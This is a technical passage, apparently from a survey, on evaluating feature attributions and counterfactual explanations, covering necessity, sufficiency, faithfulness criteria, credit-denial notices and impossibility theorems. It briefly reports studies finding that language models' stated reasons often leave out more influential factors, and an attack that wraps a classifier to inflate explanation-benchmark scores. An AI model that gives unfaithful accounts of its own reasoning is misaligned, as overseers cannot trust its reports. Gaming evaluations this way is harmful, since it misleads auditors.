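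They compute their counterfactual importance scores, the share of counterfactuals that change each feature, with two generators. One is WachterCF, their version of the search by Wachter and colleagues, which they restart from random points to get several results. The other is DiCE, short for Diverse Counterfactual Explanations, which searches for several counterfactuals at once and includes a term that favours differences between them. For the two-feature model, the published scores compare with the probabilities above as follows:

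| | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | 0.889 | 0.5 |
| Sufficiency | 0.5 | 0.111 |
| LIME | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| SHAP, replacing with training data | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| SHAP, replacing with medians | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Share of DiCE counterfactuals | 0.975 | 0.967 |
| Share of WachterCF counterfactuals | 1.0 | 0.975 |

The SHAP scores computed with training data don't fit the claim well. When x1 is added first, its contribution is its sufficiency minus the share of random inputs that get a "yes" anyway, or 0.5 − 0.028. When x1 is added last, its contribution is 1 minus the sufficiency of x2, which is the necessity of x1, 0.889. The average is 0.68, and the same calculation for x2 gives 0.29, close to the published 0.69 and 0.28. SHAP therefore weights sufficiency and necessity equally here. With n features, the first and last positions each have a weight of 1/n.

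Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021) prove in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* that the quantity SHAP assigns to a set of features measures the set's sufficiency, and that a feature's Shapley value is the average increase in sufficiency from adding that feature. But when all the other features are already in the set, the increase measures the added feature's necessity.

The counterfactual scores are also a loose match. They are nearly equal for x1 and x2, although changing x1 at random flips the decision far more often than changing x2 at random. The scores reflect which features the search changed, not how often changing each one flips the decision.

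### The experiment on credit and income data

To score LIME and SHAP, Mothilal and Tan replace the probabilities with the success rate of a counterfactual generator. If the generator has to find nCF counterfactuals for each of N inputs, the formulas are

necessity = V(only xⱼ may change) / (nCF · N)

sufficiency = [V(any feature may change) − V(xⱼ stays fixed)] / (nCF · N)

where V is the number of distinct, valid counterfactuals it finds. The sufficiency formula subtracts from the unrestricted success rate because a generator sometimes fails even when it can change everything.

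They trained neural networks on three data sets to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 (Adult-Income, 8 features), whether a borrower repays (LendingClub, 8 features) and whether someone is a good credit risk (German-Credit, 20 features). For 200 random test inputs from each data set, they tested the features that LIME and SHAP ranked first, second and third, one at a time, using DiCE and WachterCF to search for between one and eight counterfactuals per input.

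In German-Credit, none of the top three features had a necessity above 50%, and many were below 30%. The generators produced counterfactuals almost 100% of the time when they could change all the features outside the top three. The pattern was similar but weaker in Adult-Income. In LendingClub, the dominant feature was a loan grade that the company itself assigns. LIME ranked it first for 98% of inputs and SHAP for 73%. Changing LIME's top feature was almost always enough to produce one counterfactual, but the success rate fell quickly as the number requested grew.

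Higher-ranked features generally had higher necessity scores. The exception was LIME's second-ranked feature in Adult-Income, usually education. Necessity rose when the generators could change all of the top three features together, but it stayed below 100% when they had to find more than one counterfactual.

Sufficiency was near zero in Adult-Income and German-Credit because the generators could almost always change the prediction while a top feature was held fixed. In LendingClub, sufficiency measured with DiCE was below 20% even for the top feature. Mothilal and Tan conclude that highly ranked features are often neither necessary nor sufficient.

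#### Importance scores from counterfactuals

The change counts agreed well with LIME and SHAP on LendingClub, where every method picked out the loan grade. On German-Credit, the correlation between DiCE's scores and those of LIME or SHAP was below 0.25 however many counterfactuals DiCE produced, and it could turn negative as the number grew. The two features that DiCE changed most, for 98% of inputs, were the number of existing credits and the number of dependants, which LIME ranked 13th and 18th. WachterCF most often changed the credit amount, which LIME ranked 16th. Although WachterCF and DiCE are both counterfactual methods, WachterCF's scores correlated less with DiCE's than with those of LIME and SHAP.

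Some of it probably comes from unnecessary changes in the counterfactuals. Albini and colleagues, who proved when change counts equal Shapley values, compared feature rankings on 1,000 inputs before and after reducing each counterfactual to the changes needed for the flip. Rankings based on change counts shifted a lot, with rank correlations between 0.03 and 0.77, compared with 0.43 to 0.84 for SHAP values that use counterfactuals as replacements. They also scored both families on necessity and sufficiency using the same number of top features, which makes the comparison nearly like for like. The SHAP variants performed similarly to one another, while the results for change counts depended heavily on whether the counterfactuals contained unnecessary changes.

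Keshtmand, Nzoyem and Clark (2025), in *FLEX*, found closer agreement. They generated ten DiCE counterfactuals for each of 200 severe traffic accidents and counted how often each of nine features changed. Driving experience, the cause of the accident and the type of junction were the top three features by both the counts and SHAP, though in a different order. The rank correlation over all nine features works out at about 0.77. However, a feature's count varied so much between accidents (0.34 ± 0.24 for driving experience) that the average ranking is a poor guide to any single accident.

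#### Hospital admissions

Mothilal and Tan repeated their tests on a network that predicts whether an emergency patient will be admitted to hospital. It has 222 features, of which 13 come from triage, 9 are demographic and 200 are possible complaints. LIME's and SHAP's scores were almost uncorrelated for this network. DiCE ranked triage features highest, LIME ranked complaints highest and SHAP ranked demographic features highest, so an auditor who used only LIME might overlook the role of race or insurance status.

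Changing LIME's third-ranked feature produced almost twice as many counterfactuals as changing its first or second. For about 26% of patients, the third-ranked feature was the severity level assigned by the triage nurse, which DiCE often ranked among its top ten. Sufficiency was again near zero. When DiCE had to find eight counterfactuals per patient, it succeeded 68% of the time whether or not a top feature stayed fixed.

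### Problems with scoring by search

The low scores are weaker evidence against LIME and SHAP than they seem. In German-Credit, the test compares one feature with 17 others that can all change together. The larger set gives the generator more ways to flip the decision, so the single feature could score lower even if the ranking were perfect. The near-100% necessity of "the rest" and the near-zero sufficiency of the top three together are also one finding, because changing only the features outside the top three is the same experiment as holding the top three fixed. A fairer control would be three random features, or each remaining feature alone.

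The formulas also measure something different from α and β, which are shares of contexts. A generator searches specifically for contexts that flip the decision, so it determines only whether one exists. In the two-feature model, a perfect generator set to produce one counterfactual always finds one, whether it can change only x1 or only x2. Both features therefore get a necessity of 1 and a sufficiency of 0, instead of necessities of 0.889 and 0.5 and sufficiencies of 0.5 and 0.111.

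Logic-based work on explanations uses this stricter sense of sufficiency, in which no change to the other features can flip the decision. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) proves a duality between the smallest sufficient sets and the smallest flipping sets, which are sets of features whose change can flip the decision. Every sufficient set must share at least one feature with every flipping set. In the two-feature model, {x1} and {x2} are flipping sets, so the only sufficient set is {x1, x2}. A single feature can be sufficient only if every possible flip involves changing it, which is unlikely with 20 features and even less likely with 222, whichever method chose the feature.

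Results depend on the generator too. In LendingClub, sufficiency was higher with WachterCF than with DiCE because WachterCF often failed to find several different counterfactuals, and the formula counts such failures as evidence that the fixed feature was sufficient. Requiring distinct counterfactuals also caps necessity. The loan grade has seven levels, so changing it alone can produce at most six counterfactuals, and its necessity can't exceed 75% when the generator has to find eight. For a yes-or-no feature, the limit is 12.5%. This cap accounts for at least part of the fall in necessity as the number of counterfactuals requested grows. The weight of DiCE's diversity term seems to matter less, since importance scores computed with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 correlated above 0.96.

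The setup also uses one kind of explanation to judge the other. The model determines whether each candidate flips the decision, so the generator can't produce false successes, but it does determine which candidates are tested. SHAP was at a further disadvantage because Mothilal and Tan used median replacement values to save time, which they acknowledge may have weakened it. Drawing changes at random from a stated distribution would remove the generator's influence, and the test would again measure α and β.

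### LENS and LEWIS

Watson and colleagues define sufficiency and necessity as conditional probabilities over a user-specified context. Sufficiency is the share that get the decision among cases with the named feature values, like a classifier's precision. Necessity is the share that have those values among cases with the decision, like recall. Their procedure, LENS, searches for the smallest sets of features whose sufficiency reaches a threshold, then reports how much of the outcome these sets cover together.

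*Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals* (Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi, 2021) presents LEWIS, a system that computes necessity for people with a positive decision and sufficiency for people with a negative one. Necessity is the probability that an approved applicant would have been refused with a worse value of the feature, and sufficiency is the probability that a refused applicant would have been approved with a better one. LEWIS's *sufficiency* is close to what Mothilal and Tan call *necessity*, since both measure how often changing one feature flips the decision.

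The lender who requires an account and either a guarantor or a house shows how far the definitions of necessity diverge. The first row below is for the applicant with all three, and the others are for all applicants:

| Necessity defined as | Account | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|
| Share of changes to the feature that flip this applicant's decision | 1 | 0 |
| Share of approved applicants who have the feature (LENS) | 1 | 0.53 |
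| Share of approved applicants with the feature who would be refused without it (LEWIS) | 1 | 0.90 |

Sufficiency hardly varies. It is 0.19 for the account and 0.94 or 0.95 for the guarantor. Part of the gap in necessity comes from the choice of context, since LEWIS would also give the guarantor a necessity of 0 if applied to this applicant alone. A necessity score therefore means little without its definition and the group it covers.

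LEWIS also needs a causal diagram, so that a change in one feature carries over to the features it influences. In a test on synthetic credit data with known answers, its scores stayed within 5% of the truth under moderate violations of its assumption that raising a feature never hurts an applicant. It gave weight to age and sex, which affected the credit score only through savings and account status, while SHAP gave them almost none. Both results can be right, because SHAP describes which inputs the model uses and LEWIS describes what would happen if something about the person were different. LEWIS therefore shouldn't be used to mark an attribution wrong for leaving out a feature that the model never reads.

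On the real German credit data, Galhotra and colleagues found that account status and credit history had near-perfect sufficiency but low necessity. They explain that several features support a good rating, so losing one rarely overturns it. Although they used a different model, their result suggests that another reason for Mothilal and Tan's low necessity scores may be that there was no highly necessary feature for LIME or SHAP to find.

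Watson and colleagues compared LENS with SHAP on credit and spam data, using sets of one to nine features. The LENS sets had higher sufficiency at every size. Using sets of equal size makes this comparison fairer than comparing one feature with all the rest, but LENS selected its sets using the same measure that scored them. LENS also has to check every combination of features, so it is suitable only for inputs with few features.

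### Sampling instead of searching

In *A unified framework for evaluating the robustness of machine-learning interpretability* (2025), Chowdhury, Mustafa and colleagues dropped the counterfactual generator because it works poorly with many features. Using data on oil and gas prospects, they measured a feature's necessity by varying it directly and counting how often the decision flipped. They measured its sufficiency by copying its value into inputs with the opposite decision and counting how many switched. The rankings from LIME and SHAP didn't always match either score. They propose that in a robust explanation both scores should fall steadily from the top-ranked feature down. This can't be a general requirement, because the two measures rank the account and the guarantor in opposite orders, and no single ranking can follow both.

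Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, applied sampled measures of necessity and sufficiency to language models' rankings of their own reasons. Eight models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families each chose a financial adviser for 100 invented clients and rated the risk of 100 invented prompts, naming the three factors that had influenced them most. The researchers measured necessity by changing one factor and checking whether the output changed. They measured sufficiency by keeping that factor and removing the other changeable information. They ran each altered input three times.

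| | Adviser choice | Prompt risk |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation of stated order with necessity | 0.349 | 0.431 |
| Rank correlation of stated order with sufficiency | 0.354 | 0.580 |
| Responses leaving out a factor more necessary than one they named | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| Responses leaving out a factor more sufficient than one they named | 58.1% | 8.9% |

This design compares single factors with single factors, which avoids the main flaw in the German-Credit comparison. The omission rates for the adviser task are still probably somewhat too high, because they compare the best of 15 unnamed factors with the worst of three named ones. With only three runs per factor, one of the 15 can easily come out ahead by luck. The gap between the two tasks is partly due to the number of factors available, since each prompt contained only three or four.

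For adviser choice, ranking the same named factors by necessity and by sufficiency produced orders that correlated at only 0.18 to 0.35, depending on the model, so the two measures disagree in practice as well as in constructed examples. The scores also depended on the replacement rule. In tests on two of the models, the first-named factor had a mean necessity of 0.615 when a client's details were replaced with very different ones and 0.531 when they were blanked out, but the order of the three named factors stayed the same. For prompts, replacing a risky passage with another of the same type made the scores almost equal, at 0.311, 0.331 and 0.307. Pawar and colleagues had designed that replacement to preserve most of the original information, so it was more a test of whether the wording mattered than of whether the risk did.

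## Faithfulness: do importance scores match the model's behaviour?

An attribution is a list of numbers, but the tests of flips, necessity and sufficiency use only the order of the numbers or the set of top-ranked features. Most faithfulness criteria use the model's score instead of its decision, and some test the numbers themselves. Shanklin and colleagues sort the common criteria into three groups. Correspondence criteria check whether the numbers predict how the score changes. Dependence criteria check whether changing the important features changes the score. Retained-support criteria check whether the important features are enough to maintain the score on their own.

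In the formulas below, s(x) is the score for the class the model predicts for input x, φ is the attribution, and R is the set of features named in the explanation. The input with R removed is x∖R, and the input with only R kept is x[R]. Both depend on the replacement rule.

### Do the numbers predict changes in the score?

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, treat an attribution as a forecast and measure its error:

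infidelity = average over I of [ φ·I − (s(x) − s(x − I)) ]²

Here I is a list of amounts to subtract from the features, drawn from a distribution that the tester chooses. The product φ·I is the predicted fall in the score, calculated by multiplying each feature's importance by the amount subtracted from that feature and adding up the results. The inner bracket is the actual fall. Lower infidelity is better.

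In the two-feature model, with the score 0.45·x1 + 0.1·x2 and the input (1, 1), the attribution (0.45, 0.10) has an infidelity of 0 whatever the distribution of I. The SHAP values that use averages as replacements, (0.225, 0.05), are totals for a move of 0.5 in each feature, not rates per unit. If I lowers x1 by 0.5, treating them as rates gives a predicted fall of 0.1125, half the actual 0.225. Dividing them by 0.5 gives (0.45, 0.10) again. Yeh and colleagues say the two kinds of number should be compared separately for this reason.

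Which method has the lowest infidelity depends largely on the distribution of I. Yeh and colleagues prove that the gradient does if I makes a tiny change to one feature at a time. If I sets one feature at a time to zero, the best attribution is the drop in score from removing each feature alone. If I removes groups of features with suitable weights, the best attribution is the Shapley values. (In the last two cases, the attributions are rates, and multiplying them by the feature values gives the familiar totals.) If I always moves the whole input to one fixed baseline, any attribution with the right total gets a perfect score. With a baseline of (0, 0), even (0.10, 0.45) does, although it has the two features the wrong way round. An infidelity score therefore means little unless the tester also reports which changes it covers.

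The faithfulness correlation of Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, asks for less. It removes many sets S of the same size and compares the summed importance of each set with the fall in the score:

faithfulness correlation = corr over S of ( sum of φᵢ for i in S, s(x) − s(x∖S) )

The paper also proposes measures of an explanation's complexity and sensitivity. Correlation ignores scale, so doubling every importance doesn't change the score. With two features and sets of size one, there are only two points to correlate, so any attribution that ranks x1 above x2 scores 1, whether it is (0.45, 0.10) or (1, 0.99). The Shapley values of the decision, (0.5, 0.5), get no score because they don't vary. With more features, the criterion is harder to satisfy, but there are too many sets to try, so Bhatt and colleagues sample them at random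 and warn that the estimate may be inaccurate.

### Do the important features carry the score?

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled seven text data sets in which people had marked the passages that support the right answer. Since agreement with those passages doesn't show that the model relied on them, the benchmark also includes two criteria that query the model:

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x∖R)

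retained-score loss = s(x) − s(x[R])

Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the important words should lower the score. The loss in the retained-score test should be low, because the important words should be enough to keep the score up. DeYoung and colleagues call the second criterion "sufficiency", but unlike Mothilal and Tan's measure of the same name, it measures how far the score falls for a single altered input.

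DeYoung and colleagues get R from an attribution by taking the top k words, where k is the average length of the passages that people marked in that data set. They also average over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words, which amounts to sampling a deletion curve at five points. They don't claim these are the best criteria.

For tables of data, Agarwal, Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *OpenXAI*, use a pair of criteria that add noise to features instead of deleting them:

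PGI = average of | s(x) − s(x with noise on the top k features) |

PGU = average of | s(x) − s(x with noise on all the other features) |

PGI and PGU stand for prediction gap on important and unimportant features. PGI should be high and PGU low, and the benchmark summarises each over a range of k. PGI uses the absolute change in the prediction, so it increases whether the score rises or falls. Comprehensiveness keeps the sign, so it is negative for an important feature that counts against the predicted class, because removing that feature raises the score.

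Agarwal and colleagues compared six attribution methods on eight data sets, using the first 1,000 test inputs of each. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME had the best PGI on average, ahead of SHAP. The ranking on PGU was similar, except that integrated gradients was also among the best. The noise used to perturb features probably explains part of these results. A small random change to a feature changes the model's output roughly in proportion to the gradient, so PGI measures something close to the gradient itself. SHAP values instead compare the input with typical data, which may be far from it.

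Comprehensiveness and the retained-score test can rank sets of equal size differently only if features interact. In a purely additive model, the score lost by removing R and the score lost by removing all the other features add up to a fixed total, so a set that does better on one test also does better on the other. In the two-feature model, {x1} has a comprehensiveness of 0.45 and a retained-score loss of 0.10, and {x2} has the reverse.

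All these criteria depend on the model's outputs on altered inputs, which can be manipulated. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) reports an attack that wraps a text classifier in a procedure that detects whether an input is intact, stripped of its important words or reduced to them. On one data set, the comprehensiveness of LIME's explanations rose from 0.16 to 0.66, while the classifier's F1 score (a measure of predictive performance) stayed at 58.2. That of random explanations rose from 0.05 to 0.65. An honest developer wouldn't do this, and comparing explanations of one untampered model is safer than comparing scores across models. Still, the result means that a high score can come entirely from how the model treats inputs it never receives in use.

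### One form for all the criteria

Shanklin and colleagues write each criterion as three choices, which they call a faithfulness functional:

Faith(e; x, s) = A over ω drawn from ν of [ ℓ(ω; s) ]

Here e is the explanation, and ν is the distribution of comparisons, each of which pairs the input x with one altered input. The assessment ℓ records how far the model's response to that comparison favours the explanation. The aggregation A, usually an average, turns the assessments into one number. The framework leaves out ROAR, which retrains the model, because it covers only tests of a fixed model. Six of the eight criteria that they rewrite in this way are:

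| Criterion | Altered inputs | What favours the explanation | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random changes I | Small squared error in the forecast | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of one size removed | Score falls in step with summed importance | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Named features removed | Large fall in score | One comparison |
| PGI | Noise on the top features | Large change in either direction | Average |
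| Retained-score test | Only named features kept | High remaining score | One comparison |
| PGU | Noise on the other features | Small change in either direction | Average |

They then prove that these choices can reverse a verdict. Their model has four features, each 1 in the input and 0 when removed. The score is 20 with all four present, and adding a feature never lowers it. Removing one feature alone lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1 respectively. Three attributions compete, each of which names its top two features:

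| Attribution | Named features | Infidelity (low is better) | Retained-score loss (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

A different attribution scores best on each criterion, and any two criteria rank some pair of attributions in opposite order. The attribution (12, 3, 2, 1) exactly predicts the effect of removing any one feature, so its infidelity is 0 when the perturbation I removes one feature at a time. But keeping only features 1 and 2 leaves a score of 1, because they contribute almost nothing without the other two.

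Infidelity and comprehensiveness can rank attributions differently even when features don't interact. In the two-feature model, setting one feature at a time to zero lowers the output by 0.45 for x1 and 0.10 for x2. The attribution (0.45, 0.46) is closer to these drops than (1, 0), so it has the lower infidelity, 0.065 against 0.156. But it ranks x2 first, so its comprehensiveness when only the top feature is removed is 0.10, against 0.45 for (1, 0).

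Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the criteria measure different quantities, and that better estimation won't reconcile them. (Whether each criterion gives consistent results is a separate question.) In their view, every criterion requires an explanation's claim about the model to be correct, but the criteria differ on what that claim is, so the choice of criterion has to be justified by how the explanation will be used. This seems right for the criteria in the table, but it follows partly from the framework, which includes only criteria that judge an explanation by the model's outputs. The framework can't represent the deeper disagreement of someone who thinks a faithful explanation must follow the model's internal computation.

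### A credit denial

The choice has legal consequences in the United States, where a lender that refuses credit must send an adverse action notice stating the "principal reasons". The official interpretation of the rules requires these reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually scored. It doesn't prescribe a method for selecting the reasons or require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The notices are meant to discourage discrimination and to help applicants correct errors or improve their position.

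Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons by Shapley value, with an approved applicant's profile as the replacement rule. Shanklin and colleagues apply this procedure to the refused applicant from the earlier comparison of flip rates, whose Shapley values are 2 each for short credit history and high credit utilisation, 3 for delinquency and 2.5 for inquiries. (The values are on the scale of log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of default.)

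A notice with two reasons names delinquency and inquiries. But history and utilisation do harm only in combination, so correcting either one alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the named factors. Suppose approval requires a drop of 3.5. A counterfactual that changes only utilisation then succeeds, while changing delinquency, the top-ranked factor, gives a drop of 3 and another refusal. Correcting both factors in the notice would also lead to approval, with a drop of 5.5, but it requires two changes although one would be enough.

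The criteria disagree about which factors to name. Measured on the log-odds, with a total of 9.5 to account for, they give:

| Factors named | Comprehensiveness (high is better) | Retained-score loss (low is better) | Correcting them reaches 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquency and inquiries | 5.5 | 4 | Yes |
| Utilisation and delinquency | 7 | 6.5 | Yes |
| Delinquency | 3 | 6.5 | No |
| Utilisation | 4 | 9.5 | Yes |

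Comprehensiveness ranks utilisation and delinquency above the pair in the notice, and the retained-score test reverses that order. Infidelity can support either choice, depending on the perturbation I. If I corrects one factor at a time, the best attribution is (4, 4, 3, 2.5), which puts history and utilisation first. If I corrects groups of factors with the Shapley weights, the best attribution is the Shapley values.

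Shanklin and colleagues give reasons for and against the Shapley ranking. In its favour, dividing a joint effect avoids counting it twice. The four single corrections add up to 13.5, although the applicant is only 9.5 above the reference profile. The argument against it is that the notices are meant to educate applicants. If the lender's record of utilisation were wrong, a notice about delinquency and inquiries would give the applicant no reason to check it. But ranking by single corrections can also fail. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, fixing one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking attributes none of the penalty to either factor. They don't think the rules settle how to treat joint effects.

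They are more definite about the replacement rule. A notice explains why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, so the lender should compare the applicant with someone who only just qualified. One of the regulator's example methods uses people at or slightly above the passing score. The Wells Fargo procedure allows this comparison, but its published example uses a stronger profile, set at the 75th percentile of each factor.

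### The impossibility theorems

The applicant in this example was reading an attribution as a guide to what would happen if something changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that a large family of methods can't support this reading in general. The theorems have four premises:

- The method is *complete*. As with SHAP's local accuracy, its values add up to the output for the input minus the average output over the baseline data.
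- The method is *linear*. If the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function.
- The baseline includes at least some values outside the range of changes that the user is asking about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere.

Because SHAP and integrated gradients are complete and linear, and ordinary neural networks are a rich enough class of models, the attribution a feature receives can be any number, whatever the behaviour near the input. For any such behaviour and any number, some network behaves that way and has that number as the feature's attribution.

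Two models with a single feature show why. The input is 1 and the baseline is 0. Model A outputs the feature's value, so its output rises steadily from 0 to 1. Model B also starts at 0 but rises faster, reaching 1.1 at 0.9, and then falls with a slope of −1 to 1 at the input. Completeness requires the attribution to be 1 − 0 = 1 for both models. But raising the feature slightly from 1 raises model A's output and lowers model B's, and the attribution alone doesn't show which model produced it.

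Bilodeau and colleagues state the consequence as a hypothesis test. Someone uses the attribution to choose between two claims about the model, such as "raising this feature raises the output" and "raising it lowers the output". Specificity is the probability of accepting the first claim when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of accepting the second when that is true, each for the least favourable model. The theorem says that

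specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

No rule for interpreting the attribution is guaranteed to beat a coin flip. The same holds for judging whether the output responds to a feature at all, so an attribution of zero doesn't show that the model ignores the feature.

An attribution can also pass a faithfulness test and still mislead, as with models A and B. Setting the feature to 0 lowers both outputs by exactly 1, as the attribution predicts. Infidelity is therefore 0 for that change, even though the attribution can't tell us whether a small change to the feature would raise or lower the output.

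#### How far the theorems reach

The guarantee fails for the least favourable model, but attributions may be more reliable on trained models. Bilodeau and colleagues address this with a proof and experiments. They prove that for a simple family of curves, a·xⁿ − x with a drawn from a normal distribution, the sign of the attribution disagrees with the slope between 25% and 50% of the time under certain conditions on the baseline. They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image data sets. They varied one feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction and checked whether attributions correctly indicated which direction raised the output and which features mattered most. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost all cases, and results were similar for ranges from 1% to 50%. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular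 data, but no method beat guessing on images.

The experiment on direction is weaker evidence than it looks, because it relied on the assumption that a high attribution means raising the feature would raise the output. In a linear model, a feature with a positive coefficient and a below-average value has a negative SHAP value, although raising it raises the output. The assumption would therefore do badly even on a linear model, where anyone who knows the feature's average can recover its coefficient exactly from the SHAP value. This may also explain why integrated gradients generally did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline than with its average, since no value lies below the minimum.

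*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) also found that attributions tracked the size of effects better than their direction. The study directly changed each of 116 features that a sparse autoencoder had extracted from a model's internal activations. SHAP's importances correlated with the size of the effects of these changes at 0.26 and 0.28 for two kinds of classifier. The correlations with direction were −0.05 and −0.16, neither statistically significant. The linear classifier's own weights predicted direction better, with a correlation of 0.41.

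One reply to the theorems is that attributions were never meant to answer such questions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) defines attribution as splitting up a single prediction, and treats the effect of changing a feature as a separate, causal question. On this view, the theorems show only that attributions can be misused, and the Shapley values of 0.45 and 0.10 still correctly divide 0.55. But the misuse is common. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the overall result.

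The theorems leave several routes open. Linear models escape them, and the gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes. People can also query the model directly. If the score can't change faster than a known rate L, and the tester tries n random values of one feature within a distance δ, the chance of detecting an effect of at least ε is

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 5% and ε = 1%, five queries give a 92% chance, with no false alarms. The number of queries needed grows quickly when features can change together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000 for a chance of over 90%.

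#### Counterfactuals have limits too

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) show in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* that counterfactual searches mostly don't escape the problem, even though they query the model directly. They start with all the models that a person considers possible and that give the known output for the input, then keep only those that would also produce the same explanation. The explanation is informative if the remaining set is less complex than the starting set, as measured by how well its members can fit random labels. A faithful explanation can still be uninformative. For example, one that merely repeats the model's output is perfectly faithful but rules out none of the models in the starting set.

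By this standard, SHAP values are uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth, and gradients are uninformative if it could be any differentiable function. An ordinary counterfactual, meaning any point with a different decision, is uninformative in both cases, because a model flexible enough to fit any finite set of points can also fit that one. A counterfactual guaranteed to be the closest one is informative, because the decision must then be the same at every point nearer to the input. Günther and colleagues note that practical search methods give no such guarantee. All these explanations become informative for simple enough models. For example, SHAP values and ordinary counterfactuals are informative for trees of limited depth.

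The result is about learning how the model behaves on other inputs, which an auditor needs to do but an applicant may not need to. An applicant can still use a valid counterfactual to learn that this particular changed application would succeed. Günther and colleagues anticipate the objection that explanations need only concern one decision, and reply that an explanation method can't be judged formally if each explanation is considered on its own.

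Other impossibility results show that some desirable properties can't be combined. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove that no method giving a single attribution can always both point towards a better decision and change only slightly when the input changes slightly. Suppose a lender refuses everyone in a middle band and approves people on either side. Applicants near the top of the band should move up and those near the bottom should move down, so somewhere between them the advice has to reverse abruptly or point in neither direction. The proof also covers counterfactuals, which it treats as attributions that describe a change to the input. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual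 Explanations* (2026) proves that certain axioms for counterfactual methods can't all hold together.

### Can these criteria score a counterfactual?

Shanklin and colleagues restrict their framework to attributions and selected sets of features, though they say that a similar analysis may extend to counterfactuals. The simplest extension is to treat the features that a counterfactual changes as the named set R. Comprehensiveness and the retained-score test then apply, as do PGI and PGU for a set of that size. Averages over several set sizes don't apply, because a counterfactual doesn't rank the features it changes. Infidelity and the faithfulness correlation need a number for every feature, which a counterfactual doesn't supply. The size of each change can't serve as that number, because it is measured in the feature's own units, such as dollars or years, and doesn't predict how much the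 score will change.

The main information lost is the counterfactual's new feature values. In the two-feature model, (0.88, 1) is a valid counterfactual and (0.95, 1) is not, because its score of 0.5275 is still a "yes". Both change only x1, so both have a comprehensiveness of 0.45 when removal means setting a feature to zero, and the criterion doesn't distinguish the valid counterfactual from the invalid one. The valid counterfactual (1, 0.49) has a comprehensiveness of only 0.10 because x2 has a small weight. PGI also loses the direction of the change because its noise moves features both ways.

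A tester could keep the counterfactual's new values by using them as the replacement rule, so that "removing" x1 means setting it to 0.88. Comprehensiveness is then the fall in score that the counterfactual produces, here 0.054. But the counterfactual (0.5, 1) would have a comprehensiveness of 0.225, so the criterion favours changes that go further past the threshold than necessary, whereas most counterfactual methods aim for the smallest change that works.

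The functional allows a better criterion, which compares only the input and the counterfactual and assigns 1 if the decision differs and 0 if it doesn't. The average over many inputs is validity. It meets the conditions that Shanklin and colleagues set for a faithfulness criterion, since the explanation fixes the altered input and the assessment depends only on the model's scores at the two points. Validity is therefore a faithfulness criterion for the claim that the counterfactual changes the decision, just as infidelity is one for an attribution read as a forecast.

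Comprehensiveness, with equal numbers of features and a shared replacement rule, is the most usable of the six for comparing the two kinds of explanation on one scale, because both kinds imply that changing the named features matters. The retained-score test is much less fair to counterfactuals, because a counterfactual doesn't imply that the features it names are enough to produce the decision on their own. For the refused applicant, correcting utilisation is one of the two best single changes, yet utilisation alone has a retained-score loss of 9.5, the worst possible, because it raises the risk only in combination with a short history.

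## Closeness, plausibility and stability

A valid counterfactual can still be useless; for example, raising a refused applicant's income to £10 million would probably flip the decision, but it gives the applicant nothing to act on. Researchers therefore also score counterfactuals on how far they move the input, how many features they change and how realistic the result is. Attributions have similar-looking measures, but most are on a different scale.

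### Proximity, sparsity and plausibility

Proximity is the distance between the original input x and the counterfactual x′, and sparsity is the number of features that differ. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, use common versions of both:

proximity = sum over i of |xᵢ − x′ᵢ|

sparsity = number of features i for which xᵢ ≠ x′ᵢ

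Lower is better in each case.

Plausibility has no standard formula. Liedeker and colleagues take the average distance from the counterfactual to its five nearest training points. *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) fits a density model to the data and reports how likely the counterfactual is under it. *CARLA* (Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues, 2021) uses yNN, which for a valid counterfactual is the share of its five nearest data points that also get the new decision from the model. These measures can give conflicting results. A counterfactual applicant with an income of £10 million is far from all the data, but still gets a perfect yNN if the model approves all five of the nearest real applicants.

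The three properties also pull against one another. The two-feature model scores 0.45·x1 + 0.1·x2 and says "yes" from 0.5 upwards. These three counterfactuals for (1, 1) are all just past the threshold:

| Counterfactual | Proximity (sum of changes) | Euclidean distance | Sparsity |
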